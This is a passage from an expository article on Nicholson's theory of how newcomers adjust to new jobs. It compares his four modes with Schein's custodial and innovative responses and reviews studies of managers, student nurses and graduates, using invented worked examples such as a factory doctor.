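An employer's reasons for filling a post may matter as much as the induction. Wang describes the expatriate manager whom Anne-Wil Harzing, a researcher on multinational companies, nicknamed the "bear", sent abroad by headquarters to control a subsidiary directly. He may have little discretion, because headquarters has told him exactly what to install, yet run the subsidiary very differently from the local manager he replaces. A forecast based on his low discretion would be wrong about how much the job will change. Other researchers whom Wang cites would also consider how long the newcomer expects to stay and what else is changing in her life, such as a move to another country. Someone on a six-month contract has less reason to change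 herself than someone who plans to stay in the post until she retires.

### Four newcomers at a library

Suppose a city library hires four people in the same month. We use invented scores from 1 to 7 to rate each job for discretion and novelty, and each person for the two desires. Scores above 4 count as high and scores below 4 as low.

| Newcomer | Discretion | Novelty | Desire for control | Desire for feedback | Mode predicted from the job | Mode predicted from the person |
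|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataloguer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Replication | Replication |
| Branch manager | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | Determination | Determination |
| Prison outreach officer | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | Exploration | Exploration |
| Trainee book conservator | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Absorption | Exploration |

Three of the forecasts are easy. The cataloguer has done the same work with the same software at another library and is happy to keep doing it. The branch manager ran a similar branch elsewhere and has firm opinions about where the returns desk should go. The outreach officer has never been inside a prison, has no predecessor, and wants to hear what the prisoners think of her reading groups.

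The trainee conservator is harder to predict. He has left a career in furniture restoration, where he made his own decisions, to learn rare book repair under a senior conservator who has a rule for everything. Under both predictions he will change, since the work is new to him and he is keen to know how he is doing. The predictions differ on whether he will change the job, because his low discretion suggests he won't and his strong desire for control suggests he will.

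So we can still use the theory to forecast his personal development with some confidence, to see that his role development is in doubt, and to identify where the tension will come from. But we can't use it to predict which pressure will have the greater effect, because it gives only a direction for each predictor, with no weights.

The prediction depends on how we weight discretion and the desire for control. Let *w* be the weight on discretion, between 0 and 1, and 1 − *w* the weight on the desire for control. The conservator's score for role development is then 2*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 − 4*w*. With equal weights the score is 4, and we can predict nothing. If discretion counts twice as much as the desire for control, the score is about 3.3 and we predict absorption. If the desire for control counts twice as much, the score is about 4.7 and we predict exploration. So anyone who already knew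 the outcome could choose a weight to fit it.

A weighted average may also be the wrong kind of rule, because it lets a strong wish make up for a lack of opportunity. If the senior conservator inspects every page, the trainee can't change how he glues a spine, however much he wants to. In that case his lack of discretion limits his score to 2. If the senior conservator goes home at three o'clock, the trainee has more discretion than the official rules suggest, and the limit is higher. We would want to know how closely anyone supervises him before choosing a rule.

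Some evidence suggests that motive can outweigh the limits of a job. West and Rushton (1989), in *Mismatches in work role transitions*, found that student nurses with a high desire for control were more likely than others to innovate, though their training gave them little discretion. Student nurses can presumably still find small things to change that their supervisors haven't forbidden, and so can trainee conservators.

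He might also respond in ways that the four modes don't describe. He could ask for more discretion, and if he got it, the score we gave his job in the first month would be out of date. He could also quit, or keep the job and look for satisfaction elsewhere. *Resolution, Relief, and Resignation*, a qualitative study of people who felt they did not fit at work, portrays them as creating their own fit. One participant said, "I fit because I make myself fit." As the title suggests, though, people may also find relief from a misfit without resolving it, or resign themselves to it. If the conservator resigned himself, we might see what looks like absorption and never learn how much he minded.

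### The transition cycle

In *Managerial Job Change* (1988), Nicholson and Michael West placed adjustment third in a four-stage cycle of job moves, after preparation and encounter and before stabilization. *Transition Cycle*, an online guide by a careers practitioner, explains how each stage affects the next.

Preparation happens before the move and concerns how ready the person is. The conservator may know that he will be a beginner again, or he may have taken the job because he enjoyed an afternoon in the rare books room. The less prepared he is, the greater the "reality shock" of the encounter, when he starts work and has to make sense of it. Nicholson and West thought the shock depended on what had objectively changed, how far the old and new situations differed, and which expectations turned out to be wrong, whether pleasantly or not.

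During adjustment, newcomers change themselves to fit the work, the people and the culture, or change these to fit themselves. The four modes describe this stage. A researcher who interviews newcomers in their first week will mostly learn about the encounter stage, and may mistake their confusion for a willingness to do as they are told.

In the stabilization stage, people refine what they do and use goals and appraisals to begin preparing for what comes next. Those who move quickly from job to job may never reach this stage. Reaching it isn't always good, because someone who has lost a job can settle into another that makes little use of their abilities.

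The stages repeat with each move, and their effects accumulate. If the conservator spends four years suppressing his wish to decide things, he may bring a weaker desire for control to his next job, where those years will count as earlier occupational socialization. *Transition Cycle* describes the model as easy to apply in outline but questions whether its details fit as many situations as Nicholson and West claimed, because they wrote about managers changing roles.

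### How the modes relate to Schein's three responses

Nicholson's modes and Schein's responses can look like two sets of names for the same behaviour. Replication sounds custodial, and exploration sounds like the boldest kind of innovation. They are in fact answers to different questions. The modes record how much the person and the job changed. The responses record whether the newcomer accepted the job's methods and mission. If we cross them, the factory doctor can appear almost anywhere:

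| Mode | Custodial response | Content innovation | Role innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication (neither changes much) | She treats injuries as the last doctor did and remains the doctor she was | She adopts a better burn dressing and changes little else | She has always believed in prevention and spends an occasional hour looking for hazards |
| Absorption (the person changes) | She learns industrial medicine and comes to share the manager's view of the clinic | She learns industrial medicine and adopts a better burn dressing | She becomes convinced that prevention is her job but finds only an occasional hour for it |
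| Determination (the job changes) | Not possible | She rebuilds the clinic on the plan of her last one | She has always believed in prevention and turns the whole job over to it |
| Exploration (both change) | Not possible | She learns a new way of sorting patients and rebuilds the clinic around it | The injuries she sees convert her to prevention, and she turns the whole job over to it |

Two cells are impossible because a newcomer can't make large changes to a job while leaving its methods and mission as they were. The other ten can all occur. Role innovation can appear in the top two rows because a change of purpose can be as small as the doctor's Friday afternoons on the shop floor, which a scale that measures the amount of change will barely record.

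In the bottom two rows, the job changes a lot whether or not the doctor changes its mission. Rebuilding the clinic on her old plan and turning it over to prevention are both examples of determination, but the works manager would be grateful for the first and might dismiss her for the second.

The theory does partly account for purpose. In the definition that Wang quotes, the things a person may change in a job include "task objectives" as well as methods, materials, scheduling and working relationships. But role development adds them all together. Suppose we rate how much each doctor has changed those five things, again using invented numbers from 1 to 7. The doctor who rebuilds the clinic scores 1 for objectives, 7 for methods, 7 for materials, 7 for scheduling and 3 for relationships. The doctor who turns to prevention scores 7, 5, 2, 5 and 6 in the same order. Both average 5, so anyone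 who saw only the averages would conclude that the two women had done the same thing.

Even a separate score for task objectives would not show whether the mission had changed. For example, the manager could change the clinic's objective from seeing thirty patients a week to seeing forty without changing its mission.

Researchers use "role innovation" loosely, which makes the two schemes easier to confuse. Wang uses it for the whole of role development. *Role innovation in the world of work* (1987), which tested predictions from the theory on 1,700 British managers, uses it for any significant new behaviour in a role.

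Schein's responses have the opposite limitation, because they describe what the newcomer does with the job but not what happened to her own beliefs. A role innovator may have arrived already convinced that factory doctors ought to prevent accidents, or she may have become convinced after treating the same kind of injury several times. The works manager could have discovered this conviction at her interview only if she already held it.

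The omission matters most for the custodial response. Three doctors may all stitch wounds as their predecessors did, but for different reasons. The first has always thought that was her job. The second believed in prevention when she arrived but lost the belief over two years among people who didn't share it. The third still believes in it but has decided to keep quiet. If a new works manager let each of them do the job as she chose, only the third would be likely to look for unguarded machines.

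## How the predictions have been measured and tested

To test Nicholson's theory, researchers need to measure how much each newcomer has changed the job. They usually do this with a questionnaire that the newcomer fills in, so the results depend on which changes the questions cover and how the researcher adds up the answers.

### What the questionnaires ask

In 1986, Gareth Jones published five statements about what newcomers had done to their jobs, alongside his questionnaire on induction. Newcomers rate how far they agree with each statement, and the researcher adds up the ratings. A high score means the newcomer has changed the job, and a low score means a custodial response. Jones found that newcomers with more structured inductions gave more custodial responses.

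In one of the statements about procedures, newcomers say they are satisfied with the job's overall responsibilities but have changed the procedures, which is very close to the definition of content innovation. In a different statement, the newcomer reports having "changed the mission or purpose of my role", which is very close to the definition of role innovation. Because the researcher adds the two responses together, the score doesn't show which kind of change took place.

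Suppose two factory doctors rate the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreeing that the job's procedures are generally appropriate counts against innovation, so the researcher reverses that rating by subtracting it from 8. The doctor who rebuilt the clinic then scores 2, 7, 1, 7 and 5, a total of 22. Her 7s are for altering the procedures and for thinking the old ones inappropriate, and her 1 is for changing the mission. The doctor who turned from treatment to prevention also totals 22, with scores of 6, 3, 7, 2 and 4. Her 7 is for changing the mission, and her 6 is for trying to redefine what the job requires.

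A researcher could avoid this loss by adding up the two statements about procedures separately from the two about the role's purpose and requirements. The doctor who rebuilt the clinic would then score 14 for methods and 3 for purpose, and the doctor who turned to prevention would score 5 and 13. Completed questionnaires already contain the necessary answers, so anyone who has kept them could do this without surveying people again.

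Researchers still used the combined score decades later. *Newcomer Innovative Role Orientation* (2019), a conference paper on 102 recent graduates of a university in south China, used a translation of Jones's statements. It dropped the statement about appropriate procedures because people's answers to it correlated only weakly with their answers to the others. Dropping a statement for this reason is routine, but it can change who looks innovative. Without that statement, the doctor who rebuilt the clinic and the doctor who turned to prevention no longer tie, but score 15 and 20 respectively.

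A better reason to drop the statement is that it asks for an opinion, so a doctor who thinks the procedures are foolish but follows them every day is counted as innovating.

The remaining statements passed the usual check of internal consistency, which measures how far people who agree with one statement also agree with the rest. A scale can pass this check and still measure more than one thing. An exam that combined French and physics questions might pass, because strong students tend to do well in both subjects, but the total score wouldn't show which subject a student was better at.

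The paper also treats the two kinds of innovation as differing in degree, with changes to a role's aims being more radical than changes to its procedures. If that were right, adding them up would do little harm. But the factory doctors' cases show that a change to aims can be small and a change to procedures large.

In *Role innovation in the world of work*, Michael West defines role innovation more broadly, as any significant new behaviour in a role. Behaviour is easier to report than purpose, because a manager can usually remember whether she started holding a weekly meeting but may not have thought about what her job is for. However, this definition can miss a change of purpose that requires very little new behaviour. The dental receptionist who keeps a slot open for emergencies might reasonably report that she works much as her predecessor did.

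West's definition also assumes an earlier way of doing the job to compare with. Many of the managers in *Transitions into newly created jobs* had no predecessor. Everything a manager does in such a post is new to it, including the work her employer created it for. A manager who surprised her employer could therefore give the same answer as one who followed instructions.

Ashforth and Saks refined the measure by separating attempted innovation from actual innovation, whereas Jones's statements mix the two, so that people score higher both for trying to redefine a role and for having changed its purpose. Schein's graduate who tried to introduce linear programming would score high for attempts and low for results. A scale of results alone would not distinguish him from someone who had never wanted to change anything.

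Both attempted and actual innovation can concern either methods or purpose. A factory doctor who tries to introduce a new burn dressing, which the works manager refuses to buy, has attempted content innovation. If she tries to inspect machines and he forbids it, she has attempted role innovation. A researcher who knows only that her attempt failed can't tell whether the manager objected to the expense or to her idea of the job.

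### British managers

West's study of managers provides the best support for the prediction about discretion. He followed about 1,700 British men and women through job changes and tried to predict how much new behaviour they would report afterwards. Discretion was a consistent predictor, as were growth needs (a person's desire for challenge, learning and achievement at work) and the amount of innovation the manager had reported earlier.

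Discretion is one of Nicholson's predictors, and earlier innovation fits his claim that people carry habits from one job to the next. Growth needs are harder to place in his theory, because someone who wants to learn may have little interest in controlling her surroundings or getting feedback. West concluded that the theory needed to include more social and motivational factors.

A predictor can be consistent but weak. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. With 1,700 people, a correlation of about 0.05 is significant, though a predictor with that correlation accounts for only about a quarter of one per cent of the differences between people. With 145 people, the correlation has to reach about 0.16. A weak influence can therefore be significant in a large survey of managers but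 not in a small study of nurses, even if it is equally strong in both.

Selection is another difficulty. People who like changing things may look for jobs that let them, and employers may give such jobs to people with a record of changing things. Suppose there are 100 restless managers and 100 settled ones. Whatever the job, 80 per cent of the restless managers change it and 20 per cent of the settled ones do. If 75 restless managers and 25 settled ones hold the 100 jobs with high discretion, 65 of those jobs will change. The remaining managers hold the 100 jobs with low discretion, and only 35 of those will change. Discretion would seem to nearly double the number of jobs changed, although it has no effect in this example.

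West's study partly answers this objection, because both discretion and earlier innovation appeared as predictors. If discretion were only a sign that a manager was a habitual innovator, her earlier innovation should have accounted for most of its apparent effect. But a manager's past behaviour is an imperfect guide to what she wants. Someone who was never free to change her old job, and who took the new one to escape it, would score low on earlier innovation but strongly want to make changes.

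West also found that managers who reported more innovation tended to report more personal change and more satisfaction. This supports Nicholson's decision to let the two kinds of change vary separately, because if people changed their jobs instead of themselves, those who did more of one should do less of the other. It also suggests that the four modes are not equally common. If we split people at the midpoint on each kind of change, any positive correlation between the two would put more people under replication or exploration than under absorption or determination. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, the shares would be about 60 per cent and 40 per cent.

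West suggested that opportunities to innovate contribute to well-being at work, and that people who can adapt themselves are the ones who use these opportunities. This is plausible, but satisfaction may also come first. A manager who likes her new job may put more effort into improving it, and may also remember more improvements when answering a questionnaire.

West's study and *Transitions into newly created jobs* probably share many of the same people, since West worked on both and published them in the same year, so we shouldn't count them as independent confirmations. *Transitions into newly created jobs* examined how managers' satisfaction and personal change were related to the job's characteristics, their sources of information about the role, the organization's culture, and their motivation, self-image and anxiety before the move. West, Nicholson and Rees concluded that the results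 generally supported Nicholson's predictions, but that some of his concepts needed refining. Because the outcomes were satisfaction and personal change, the results are more relevant to when a job changes the person than to when the person changes the job.

They also cast some doubt on the assumption, shared by Jones and by Van Maanen and Schein, that newcomers are anxious. West, Nicholson and Rees found that theories that people use a radical job change to grow applied more widely than theories that they try to cope with the stress of it. Managers who take a new post usually have years of experience and often wanted the move, so anxiety may explain less about them than about young people starting their first job.

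### Student nurses

West and Rushton used questionnaires and diaries to study 145 student nurses at various stages of training, asking what happens when predictions based on the person differ from those based on the job. Students with a high desire for control innovated more than the others despite having little discretion. They also reported more personal change, surprise and emotional frustration.

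The setting removes part of the selection problem. Managers can look for jobs with more discretion, but these students had all entered training that offered little of it, so differences in discretion are unlikely to explain why some innovated more than others. This also makes the study a poor test of discretion's effects, because testing them requires comparing people who have discretion with people who don't.

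Diaries help with memory, because a student who writes down in the evening that she rearranged a dressing trolley doesn't have to reconstruct the episode months later. But she still decides what is worth writing down, and a student who wants control may take more notice of rearranging the trolley than one who moved it because it was in the way.

Comparing students at different stages also does not easily show the effect of time. West and Rushton suggested that low-discretion environments frustrate people who are trying to adjust to a mismatch and make them think of leaving. If some of the most frustrated students left, a larger share of those in the later stages would be people who could tolerate the work. Third-year students might then look calmer or more obedient than first-year students even if nobody had changed.

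The personal change is the most surprising result, since Nicholson expected a desire for control to change the job and not the person. It happens possibly because a student who can't alter a ward's routine can still gain some control by becoming skilled enough for senior nurses to trust her.

### Graduates and other new hires

Research on people starting with a new employer gives the theory less support. Ashforth and Saks tested it directly in *Work-role transitions* (1995), which followed business school graduates into their first jobs. They surveyed 295 after four months and 223 after ten, and found mixed support for the theory.

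About a quarter of the graduates had dropped out of the survey by the second questionnaire, which matters if they had adjusted differently from those who stayed. Ashforth and Saks (1996) found that graduates with less structured inductions, who innovated more, also intended more strongly to quit. If those who quit were less likely to return the second questionnaire, the survey would have lost some of its most innovative participants. The 1996 study also surveyed business graduates at four and ten months, so the two papers may well describe the same people.

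A 1995 study by Black and Susan Ashford (not the Ashforth of Ashforth and Saks) is stronger evidence against the theory. It examined what leads new hires to change themselves or their jobs. Discretion and novelty, the two job characteristics Nicholson used as predictors, had little effect on either. New hires' needs for control and feedback affected how much they changed themselves, but not how much they changed their jobs. Black and Ashford concluded that the variables in earlier theories may be only moderate predictors.

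In both this study and the study of student nurses, people who wanted more control changed themselves more, which the theory doesn't predict. Those who wanted more control also made more changes to their work among the nurses, but not among the new hires. This difference may be because the two studies counted different things. A nurse's diary can pick up very small changes, while a new hire answering a questionnaire may not think of them as changes to the job.

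The findings on discretion from West's managers and Black and Ashford's new hires also conflict. This may be because most of the new hires were in junior posts with similar amounts of freedom, so their discretion varied little. Suppose the correlation between discretion and changes to the job is 0.40 across all jobs. If discretion has the same effect on each person but a group's discretion scores vary only half as much as usual, we would expect a correlation of about 0.21 in that group, which a small study could easily miss. This explanation would make the new hires' results consistent with the prediction, but it needs evidence that their jobs were in fact alike.

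Discretion may also take time to have an effect. A graduate who is free to change her job has to find out what it involves before she can sensibly do so. In the survey of 35 occupations reported in *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, experts thought that newcomers took longer to become clear about their roles in work with more autonomy and less structure. A questionnaire at four months may therefore reach people in loosely controlled jobs while they are still confused, when those in tightly controlled jobs have already settled in.

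Black is better known for research on expatriate managers, but much of that work measures how well adjusted managers feel to their work and to life in the new country. A manager can feel well adjusted because she has changed the job, because she has changed herself, or because the new office is very like the old one, so we can't tell from how adjusted she feels which of Nicholson's four modes she is in.

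### Induction and the supervisor's expectations

The findings on induction are more consistent. Allen and Meyer (1990) repeated and extended an earlier study, and also found that newcomers' experiences of induction were negatively related to their later innovation. Jones and Ashforth and Saks reported similar results, so the link between structured induction and less change to the job is the most frequently repeated finding in this group of studies.

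Ashforth and Saks found that structured induction was linked to less attempted innovation as well as less actual innovation. This suggests that structure affects what newcomers try to do, and that employers aren't simply blocking more of their ideas. But it leaves open whether structure also makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose newcomers with loose inductions make ten attempts each and those with structured inductions make six. If half the attempts succeed in both groups, the first group makes five changes each and the second makes three, only because the second group tried less often.

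Most of these studies combine several induction tactics into one measure of structure. Black and Ashford's results suggest that this hides differences between the tactics. Having a fixed timetable for induction affected how much new hires changed their jobs, while support from established staff affected how much new hires changed themselves. The second result fits the theory, which links support from colleagues to personal development. The theory covers timetables less, and predicts instead that the presence or absence of a predecessor is the part of induction that influences changes to the job.

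Another problem is that the same newcomer usually describes both the induction and its effects. In *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2024) criticize Jones's questionnaire, the main one on induction, for measuring how newcomers perceive their treatment rather than what the employer does. Studies often survey only one person from each organization, so researchers can't tell whether differing answers reflect different inductions or different perceptions of the same one. A confident graduate may pay little attention to her training and so describe it as loose, and her confidence may also lead her to describe herself as an innovator.

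Even a small bias shared by two self-reports can produce a medium correlation between them. Suppose some people tend to portray themselves as independent whatever the question. If this tendency correlates at 0.5 with their reports of a loose induction and also with their reports of changing the job, the two reports will correlate at 0.25 even if nothing else connects them. Bauer and colleagues class correlations between 0.09 and 0.26 as medium.

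We could ask supervisors instead, but they can also miss or misjudge changes. The works manager may not notice that the doctor has started asking patients how their accidents happened. If he does notice her inspections, he may report that she is neglecting her work. It would be better to use both the newcomer's and the supervisor's accounts, especially for changes of purpose.

Supervisors can also influence innovation by expecting it, as the study of graduates in south China found. *Newcomer Innovative Role Orientation* asked the graduates four months after graduation whether their supervisors expected them to be creative. Two months later, it asked how engaged they felt at work, whether they felt like insiders, and how they had changed their jobs. Those whose supervisors expected more creativity reported more innovation. A difference of one standard deviation in expectations went with a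 difference of about a third of a standard deviation in innovation (standardized coefficient 0.34).

The paper attributes this to engagement, meaning the energy and dedication people feel at work. When the analysis included engagement, the coefficient for the supervisor's expectations fell to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant, while the coefficient for engagement was 0.37. But the graduates answered the questions about engagement and innovation at the same time, so innovation could have increased engagement instead. A graduate whose boss lets her redesign a report may become more engaged because she can see her own work in it.

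The link between engagement and innovation depended on how far the graduates felt they belonged. Innovation rose steeply with engagement among those who felt like outsiders, with a slope of 0.62, but the slope among those who felt like insiders was only 0.13 and could have been due to chance. The paper suggests that insiders avoid innovation because they have a position to protect, while outsiders have less to lose. It cites research in which employees with sparser networks of colleagues showed more innovation.

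These results come from 102 of the 178 graduates who gave usable answers to the first survey. The researchers found no significant differences between those who answered only once and those who answered twice, but with so few people they could have missed moderate ones. The graduates had been in their jobs for an average of 97 days, and nearly half worked in finance and auditing, where many procedures are compulsory. The study tested its own model, not Nicholson's, but it is still relevant to his theory because it examines the kind of social influence that West thought was missing.

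It doesn't show whether newcomers change the purpose of their jobs when supervisors expect creativity. A boss who tells an auditor to be creative probably wants a better spreadsheet or a quicker way to check invoices, and might regret the encouragement if she decided that her job was to protect the public from her clients.

### What the largest review leaves out

A meta-analysis that included innovation could in principle settle some of these disagreements by combining the results of many studies. Bauer and colleagues' meta-analysis of newcomer studies did not analyse innovation. They identified 256 studies and included the 183 that had enough comparable data. Their measures of early adjustment were acceptance by colleagues, clarity about the role, mastery of the tasks and a sense of fitting in. Their later outcomes were job satisfaction, commitment, performance, well-being, intention to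 leave and whether newcomers left.

In the review, structured induction correlated positively (0.24 to 0.40) with all four measures of early adjustment, but the smaller group of studies that measured innovation found less of it after structured induction. Both findings can be true, because a newcomer may understand her job, do it well and get on with everyone without changing anything about the job. An employer who looked only at the adjustment results could reasonably conclude that structure is good for newcomers, and overlook its association with less innovation.

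Acceptance raises the same difficulty. When Bauer and colleagues analysed the influences together, acceptance was the only measure of early adjustment that predicted satisfaction, commitment, performance, well-being and intention to stay. In the study of graduates in China, feeling like an insider weakened the link between engagement and innovation. If both results hold up, the newcomers whom most researchers would call the best adjusted may include many who have stopped trying to change their jobs.

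The nearest thing to innovation in the meta-analysis is "job change negotiation", which means discussing changes to the job with other people. Bauer and colleagues treat it as something newcomers do to adjust, not as a result of adjustment. It correlated at 0.18 with acceptance by colleagues and had no significant relation with clarity or mastery. The correlation with acceptance was 0.38 in countries they classed as more collectivist and hierarchical, such as China, and 0.08 in more individualistic and egalitarian countries.

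The correlations for negotiation are a poor substitute for evidence about innovation. A doctor who asks the works manager whether she may inspect the machines is negotiating, but one who starts inspecting them without asking is not. Colleagues may not accept the two approaches equally, and a negotiation that ends in refusal does not change the job.

The review shows that researchers tend to follow newcomers only briefly. On average, the first survey came nearly three months after newcomers started their jobs, and the last came almost six months after the first. That is long enough to find out whether someone has learned the work, but too short to observe a change like the factory doctor's two-year shift from treatment to prevention.

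### Which predictions survive

Nicholson's predictions don't stand or fall together. The evidence differs from one predictor to another, and sometimes from one group of workers to another.

| Prediction | Main results | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|
| More discretion leads to more change to the job | Consistent support among British managers; little effect among new hires | Fairly well for managers, uncertain for junior staff |
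| More novelty leads to more change in the person | General support for the theory among managers in newly created jobs; little effect among new hires | Uncertain |
| Desire for control leads to more change to the job | Support among student nurses; no effect among new hires | Uncertain |
| Desire for feedback leads to more change in the person | Support among new hires | Reasonably well, on little evidence |
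| Earlier work experience affects later adjustment | Managers' earlier innovation predicted later innovation | Fairly well, for habits of innovation |
| Structured induction leads to less change to the job | Repeated support among newcomers | Best, though mostly from newcomers' own reports |

To forecast whether a newcomer will change a job, we would start with how she behaved in earlier jobs, how much discretion this one allows, and how closely the employer structures her first months. We would give less weight to her desire for control, because a strong desire may mean that she changes herself rather than the job. We would also be more confident in forecasts about managers than about graduates, since the results for discretion come mainly from managers.

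Even if every prediction in the table were well supported, that wouldn't confirm the four modes. Discretion and novelty might each have an effect only on average, and the people affected by one might not be the people affected by the other. To show that high discretion and high novelty together produce exploration, a researcher would have to find people who had both and check that they had changed both their jobs and themselves.

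### Testing methods and purposes separately

None of these studies reports separate results for content innovation and role innovation. Jones's scale combines them, West's definition covers both, and Ashforth and Saks divided innovation by whether it succeeded. West ended his study of 1,700 managers by recommending typologies of role innovation, which in his usage includes content innovation.

The gap probably matters, because there are reasons to doubt that the same conditions produce both kinds of change. A newcomer who is free to choose her methods isn't always free to change her goals. If she has plenty of freedom over methods, she may also be content with her job and so have less reason to question its purpose.

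Suppose that 100 newcomers have high discretion over their methods and another 100 have low discretion. In the high-discretion group, 40 people change only their methods and 2 change the purpose of the job. In the low-discretion group, 20 change only their methods and 4 change the purpose, perhaps because frustration made them question it. A researcher who counted both kinds of change together would find 42 innovators in the first group and 24 in the second, and conclude that discretion encourages innovation. That would be true of changes in method but false of changes in purpose, which are too rare in this example to affect the total much.

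A better test would record the job's mission before the newcomer arrived and measure her discretion over goals separately from her discretion over methods. After one, two and three years, she and her manager would each classify what had changed. We would expect discretion over methods to predict content innovation. If discretion over goals predicted role innovation, discretion would explain both kinds of change, provided that researchers measured the right kind for each. If it didn't, we would have to look elsewhere for the causes of role innovation, such as in the newcomer's profession or in allies who share her view of the job.

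The test would need a large sample. If 3 newcomers in 100 change the purpose of their jobs, a sample the size of West and Rushton's would include about four of them, and even a sample of 1,700 managers would include only about fifty.

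## What it takes to change the purpose of a job

Changes of purpose may be rare partly because a newcomer can seldom make one alone. The factory doctor can try a new burn dressing and go back to the old one the next day. She is free to choose the dressing, and the works manager already judges dressings by whether burns heal faster. He has no such standard for a clinic meant to prevent accidents. He hired her to treat injuries, and the company pays for dressings but not inspections and reviews her each year on how many patients she treats.

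To change the mission and keep it changed, she needs the consent of the people who assign, fund and judge the job. In a small factory, the works manager may do all three. In a larger one, a personnel department writes the job description, an accountant approves the spending and a chief medical officer reviews her work. If each had a 70% chance of agreeing and they decided independently, all three would agree only about a third of the time. In practice they influence one another, so she might improve her chances by starting with the one the others respect.

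Changing a job's purpose also depends on colleagues. *Roles* explains that people divide a large goal into parts that one person can handle, so each role achieves its result only if it fits the others. If the doctor spends her mornings inspecting machines, the foremen have to drive injured workers to the hospital and the fitters have to make guards for the machines. They can't forbid her new mission, but they can delay it by doing this extra work very slowly.

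Some new methods need consent too. Rebuilding the clinic costs money, and the manager may refuse. But they would still agree on the goal, so she can come back with figures on healing times and hope to persuade him. Figures on accidents prevented won't help her if he doesn't think preventing accidents is her job.

### Induction practices and the three responses

Van Maanen and Schein expected different kinds of induction to favour each response:

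| Response | Induction practices that favour it |
|---|---|
| Custodial response | Sequential (steps in a known order), variable (no known timetable), serial (an experienced person to copy), divestiture (pressure to give up one's old identity) |
| Content innovation | Collective (in a group), formal (apart from established staff), random (no known order of steps), fixed (a known timetable), disjunctive (nobody to copy) |
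| Role innovation | Individual (alone), informal (among established staff), random (no known order of steps), disjunctive (nobody to copy), investiture (acceptance of the newcomer as she is) |

The custodial practices give newcomers an example to copy and a set order of steps. Both kinds of innovation require the employer to remove these. For content innovation, training people together and away from the daily work lets the employer teach new techniques and show that it wants them used. A known timetable also spares newcomers from worrying about when they will move up.

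Role innovation requires support of a more personal kind. Van Maanen and Schein thought that a newcomer needs encouragement to reject a job's mission, and that other members can give it only privately and one to one, because encouraging her looks disloyal. They thought she also needs colleagues who accept her as she is, so that she keeps the convictions she arrived with. If they were right, an employer that puts every recruit through an excellent course on new techniques will get more content innovation and possibly less role innovation.

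Epstein's one-line summary hides this difference, but it does point to a tension in the theory. When Van Maanen and Schein considered formal induction on its own, they thought it most likely to produce custodial responses, yet they included it among the practices that favour content innovation. The two claims are compatible if newcomers learn whatever the trainers teach. A formal course can spread new welding techniques or preserve company procedure, depending on what it covers. This supports Hart's complaint that researchers who study induction tactics neglect the content of the messages that go with them.

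In Epstein's account of the theory, learning alone and on the job can lead to either innovative or non-innovative responses, depending on who does the teaching. A doctor who learns about the factory from a nurse with a drawer full of accident reports will get a different idea of the clinic than one taught by the production foreman.

Epstein tested the one-line version of the theory on the engineering group of a computer firm. The version she used had a seventh choice, between career systems in which one failure ends a person's chances and systems in which everyone can keep competing. Six of the seven practices were the ones she expected in an innovative organization. But the firm had no fixed timetables for promotion, which should have made people anxious and conformist. Epstein attributed this to the firm's rapid growth of more than 20 per cent a year for six years. Her evidence can't establish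 that the practices caused the innovation, since she chose a firm that was already innovative and asked supervisors, not newcomers, about it. She also didn't ask whether any engineer had changed the purpose of a job.

*Role innovative behaviors within the process of organizational socialization* (Ogawa, 2009) reviews studies that measured the practices one at a time. Newcomers with an experienced person to copy innovated less in Allen and Meyer's study and in Black's 1992 study of 220 American senior managers abroad, as the theory predicts. Black's managers innovated more after collective induction, which fits the prediction for content innovation. But fixed timetables were associated with less innovation among those managers and Black and Ashford's new hires, which counts against that prediction.

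Ogawa is one of the few researchers to have measured the two kinds of innovation separately, in a survey of 113 people aged 30 or under at a public job placement office in Japan. Those who had learned more about their job, colleagues and organization reported more content innovation and more custodial behaviour, but not more role innovation. Those who had learned more about themselves reported more role innovation. This makes sense, because people have to know a method well to preserve or improve it, while someone who rejects a job's purpose needs another idea of what she is there to do.

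It also fits Van Maanen and Schein's view that role innovators need colleagues who leave their identity intact. But the survey can't show which came first, since someone who fights over the purpose of her job may learn a lot about herself in the process. A job placement office is also a poor place to find successful role innovators, because many of the people there have presumably left their jobs or want to.

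### Negotiating with the manager

The most direct way for the doctor to change her mission is to ask. If the works manager agrees, she has the consent of the person who assigns the job before she has put any work into the change. If he refuses, she has lost little. The best time to ask is hard to judge. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013) suggest that tension between employees' self-expression and the employer's control is perhaps most likely when people first join. Before she accepts the offer, the doctor has some bargaining power because she can still turn it down, but she has never seen the shop floor.

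Asking for an assignment may work better than asking for a new mission. Revsbæk, whose thesis draws on 34 interviews with newcomers, their colleagues and their managers, advises managers who want innovation to give newcomers tasks that are strategically important or new to the department. The works manager could ask the doctor for a three-month review of accidents without admitting that he had misunderstood the purpose of the doctor's job. Revsbæk also found that the relationship between the manager and the established staff affects a newcomer's entry. If the manager and the clinic nurse distrust each other, the doctor may lose the nurse's help by making an agreement with the manager.

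There is little evidence on how often such requests succeed. Bauer and colleagues' meta-analysis didn't examine what such negotiations achieved. Denise Rousseau, an organizational psychologist, uses the term "idiosyncratic deals" for terms that employees negotiate for themselves. Research on these deals mostly concerns hours, training, pay and tasks.

A manager also can't authorize changes to work he doesn't control. Schein's graduate had his employer's agreement to introduce linear programming, but the production department stopped him.

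### Conforming first or dissenting from the start

If the manager isn't ready to agree, the doctor can try to become someone he listens to. Edwin Hollander, an American social psychologist, proposed in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958) that members of a group earn credit by being competent and keeping to its norms, and use it up when they deviate. The group will listen to an odd proposal from a member with plenty of credit, but it ignores or excludes a member who has run out.

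Hollander tested this in 1960 on groups of engineering students. In each group he planted a confederate who was very good at the group's task but broke its rules of procedure, in some groups early and in others late. The confederate had more influence if he had followed the rules at first. On this view, the doctor should spend a year stitching wounds quickly and well before she mentions the machines.

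A newcomer's appearance may matter too. Ibarra (1999), in *Provisional selves*, notes that people who fail to convey the image others expect of their role become less effective in it. If the doctor wears overalls and carries a clipboard, workers may be less willing to show her their injuries, which she needs to know about to decide which machines to guard.

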